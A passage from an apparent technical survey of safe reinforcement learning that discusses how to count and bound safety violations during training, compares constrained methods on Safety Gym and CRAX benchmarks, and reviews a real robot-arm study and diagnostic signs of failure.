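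The count of safety violations during training has to come from the agent's own experience. *CAPSULE* (2026) instead reports violations from 10 test episodes after each policy update, which shows whether the policies become safer but not how many accidents happened during training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) recommends the cost rate, the total cost over the training run divided by the number of steps.

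The cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training, can hide instability. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is a cost of 25 per episode. One agent has a cost of 25 in every episode, and another alternates between 0 and 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, but the second exceeds the limit in half of its episodes. A long run can also hide a bad start. If an agent has a cost of 100 in each of its first 100 episodes and 10 in each episode afterwards, its average cost per episode is 55 after 200 episodes but only 19 after 1,000.

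*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) averages only the excess over the limit and divides it by the limit, which gives 0 for the steady agent and 0.5 for the alternating one. Wendl and colleagues report the largest cost recorded during training, which suits an operator who can't tolerate a single bad phase. In their simulations, each recorded cost is an average over 128 episodes, so one disastrous episode might still not show up.

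The number of violations also depends on how a violation is defined. In the real-robot experiments of *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode ends early only if the arm stays outside its permitted workspace for several steps in a row. Counting only these early endings would miss every shorter breach.

### What a clean record proves

If each episode has a probability p of a violation, n independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean episodes give 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. *COP-Q* (2026) counts how often simulated robots fall in 1,000 test episodes of the final policy. The 95% upper limit on a robot's true fall rate would be about 0.3% if it never fell and about 0.47% if it fell once.

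Showing that fewer than one in a million episodes has a safety violation takes about three million episodes without one. If each lasts 12 seconds, a real robot would have to run nonstop for nearly 14 months. The fastest tasks in CRAX run at about a million steps per second, so three million episodes of 1,000 steps would take less than an hour, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

The 3/n rule assumes a fixed policy, but a learning agent's policy changes in response to earlier episodes. A training run without failures still limits the average risk of the policies the agent used, but not the risk of its latest one. Suppose 1,000 training episodes pass without a failure, which puts the average risk below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The risk may have been zero in the first 900 episodes and 2% in each of the last 100, for an average of 0.2%. Such a run has a 13% chance of producing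 no failures, yet its final policy fails in one episode out of 50.

Risk can easily rise as the agent learns, because many safe-exploration methods let it move closer to danger as data accumulate. The operator should therefore freeze the final policy and test it on new episodes, under the conditions where it will be used. If learning resumes, the count of test episodes has to start again.

When evaluating a training method, each whole training run counts as one independent observation. Five runs without a violation, the number in Wendl and colleagues' race-car test, are compatible with a chance as high as 45% that the next run has one, at 95% confidence. With three runs, as in Vignola and colleagues' car test, that chance could be as high as 63%.

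Averages over few runs are also unreliable. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods 20 times on each of eight tasks and calculated how far the 95% confidence interval for the final reward or cost extended to either side of the average. It extended by about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs had similar results by chance, so the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20.

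### Safety Gym and its successors

The standard early benchmark is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). It combines three simulated robots, three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two difficulty levels with hazards, which makes 18 environments. The robots have to avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects, and the layout changes in every episode. Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1.

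Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. A run of 10 million steps can therefore include 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the limit on average. That number may be acceptable if the agent is bumping into a cushion, but not if it is hitting a person.

Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a common policy gradient method that ignores cost, with constrained methods. PPO-Lagrangian, a primal-dual version that penalizes cost, nearly eliminated PPO's excess cost by the end of training but earned only 24% of its reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, which tries to keep each policy update within the cost limit, earned 78% of PPO's reward but still had 59% of PPO's excess cost. They also point out that standard model-free methods that don't store and reuse old experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

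Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used successor from 2023, adds tasks in which walking robots must obey a speed limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this benchmark's budgets apply to expected total cost. Meeting a budget therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe at every step.

CRAX has eight tasks with three difficulty levels each, or 24 settings. The table shows the final policies' results after 500 million steps, averaged over ten runs. A win means the highest reward among the methods that stayed below a cost of 25.

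| Method | How it treats cost | Settings within the limit | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learns a price for cost | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the price faster and more smoothly | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward | 50% | 1 |
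| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 12% | 2 |

In the best results, the agent meets the cost limit and keeps most of the reward. In the hardest box-pushing task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 40.8, about 18% less than PPO's 49.5, but its cost was 24.3, compared with 461.3 for PPO. PPO-Lagrangian also met the limit, but earned only 5.8.

The share of settings within the limit can make a method look worse or better than it is. PPO-Lagrangian's only miss was a cost of 25.3, which counts the same as PPO's 1,244.7 in one of the speed-limit tasks. In the hardest setting for a six-legged robot that must walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground, five methods met the limit because they hardly moved, and their reward was at most 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO.

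Rankings also depend on tuning. In the easiest box-pushing task, changing one general PPO setting raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, well above FOCOPS's reward.

### Which methods still break the limit during training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured excess cost during training for four methods at the easiest level. On the humanoid robot's speed-limit task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all exceeded the limit during training but met it at the end. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout, but its final reward was less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's. All four methods clearly exceeded the limit in two navigation tasks, because the agent first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

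P3O learned fastest on average but had the most excess cost on almost every task. Someone who saw only the final results might choose it for a real machine and have the most accidents.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most methods struggled to stay consistently safe on another set of simulated tasks because they kept oscillating around the limit.

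*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate safety filters greatly reduced or eliminated training violations on Safety-Gymnasium, while matching or exceeding the reward of constrained methods. But these filters must be built before training, so the comparison partly measures the value of prior knowledge.

A count of zero violations can also mean that the agent never trained in the real environment. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), several methods had no training violations because they trained entirely in a learned simulator. In a driving task, an ordinary agent that trained in the actual environment spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe. The zero doesn't include any accidents that happened while collecting data for the simulator, and the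 final policy still needs its own test.

### Learning on a real robot arm

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a Franka robot arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas around a motherboard. A safety critic estimates the risk of each action and its own uncertainty. If either is too high, a recovery policy takes over.

Each method had three training sessions of three hours. With SEVI, the robot had an average of 15 unsafe events per session, or one every 12 minutes, and the final policy succeeded in 83% of attempts. Without a filter, there were 56 unsafe events and the success rate was 71%. A version of SEVI that ignored uncertainty had 32 unsafe events and a success rate of 66%. Shithil and Liu count a continuous failure as a single event and say their method can't guarantee zero violations.

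The method needed a lot of prior knowledge. It used 50 successful demonstrations and 200 recordings of a person steering the robot away from near-failures. The critic also learned from hand-labelled failures, and Shithil and Liu used another 50 failed attempts to set its thresholds. The 15 events per session exclude these earlier failures, though a person may have staged them under safer conditions.

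The critic detected 82% of unsafe attempts under familiar conditions, but only 57% after Shithil and Liu added new objects and rearranged the cables. An operator who moves such a robot to another workbench therefore can't assume the violation rate will stay the same.

### What simulated tasks leave out

Simulated hazards often do much less harm than real ones. In Safety Gym, a dangerous area is a circle on the floor. When a robot enters it, the simulator records a violation and the robot drives on undamaged, so the task doesn't test whether the agent avoids permanent mistakes. The simulator also detects every violation immediately and correctly, whereas Shithil and Liu had to mark the first moment of each failure by hand. Wendl and colleagues' real car had delays in both its controls and its position measurements.

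Many benchmarks also give the agent precise readings of its own position and its surroundings. Tomilin and colleagues tested agents on the eight CRAX tasks with only camera images. On five of the tasks, no method learned a useful policy, even without a cost limit. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward and didn't reliably stay within the limit. MiniGridSafe can't test how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

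*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports fewer falls during training, but only for simulated robots. It states that the method doesn't replace emergency stops, human supervision or formal safety validation, and that its recovery controller can fail.

### Signs of failure

The records can often show what went wrong.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Violations inside the certified region | A wrong model, or a constant or noise bound that is too low | Whether measurements fall outside the predicted intervals |
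| The certified region stops growing early | A constant that is too high, or a safe seed cut off from other safe regions | Whether a lower constant, if justified, would certify more |
| The agent visits only a small part of the certified region | Too little exploration | Whether the agent still tries alternatives to its first good route |
| The shield or backup acts on most steps | A shield that is too cautious, or an agent that isn't learning | How often the learned policy acts, and what it earns |
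| Control keeps switching at the edge of the safe region | A shield that steps in too late | Whether the agent still makes progress on its task |
| Low cost and almost no reward | An agent that has learned to do nothing | The reward of a safe policy that does the task |

A single violation inside the certified region doesn't prove that an assumption is wrong, because a guarantee with a 5% failure probability allows violations in one run out of 20. The operator should still stop the run, because every later certificate relies on the same model and constants.

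A narrow visit map is harmless if the best policy stays within the area the agent visited, but the map alone can't show whether it does. Some of Brorholt and colleagues' agents missed better routes outside the area they had visited.

Frequent intervention early in training is normal. In a representative SEVI run, it became rarer as the robot got better at the task. If the intervention rate stays high, the backup controller may be responsible for the clean record, as it was for Goodall and Belardinelli's one-legged robot. If the rate falls, the agent may have become safer or stopped trying anything new, so the operator should compare the rate with the reward and the visit map.

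*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) explains why control may keep switching. A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region, or leave it stuck and unable to finish its task. The paper's shield checks several steps ahead and simulates its own future corrections, so the agent can choose a safe action that still leads toward the goal.
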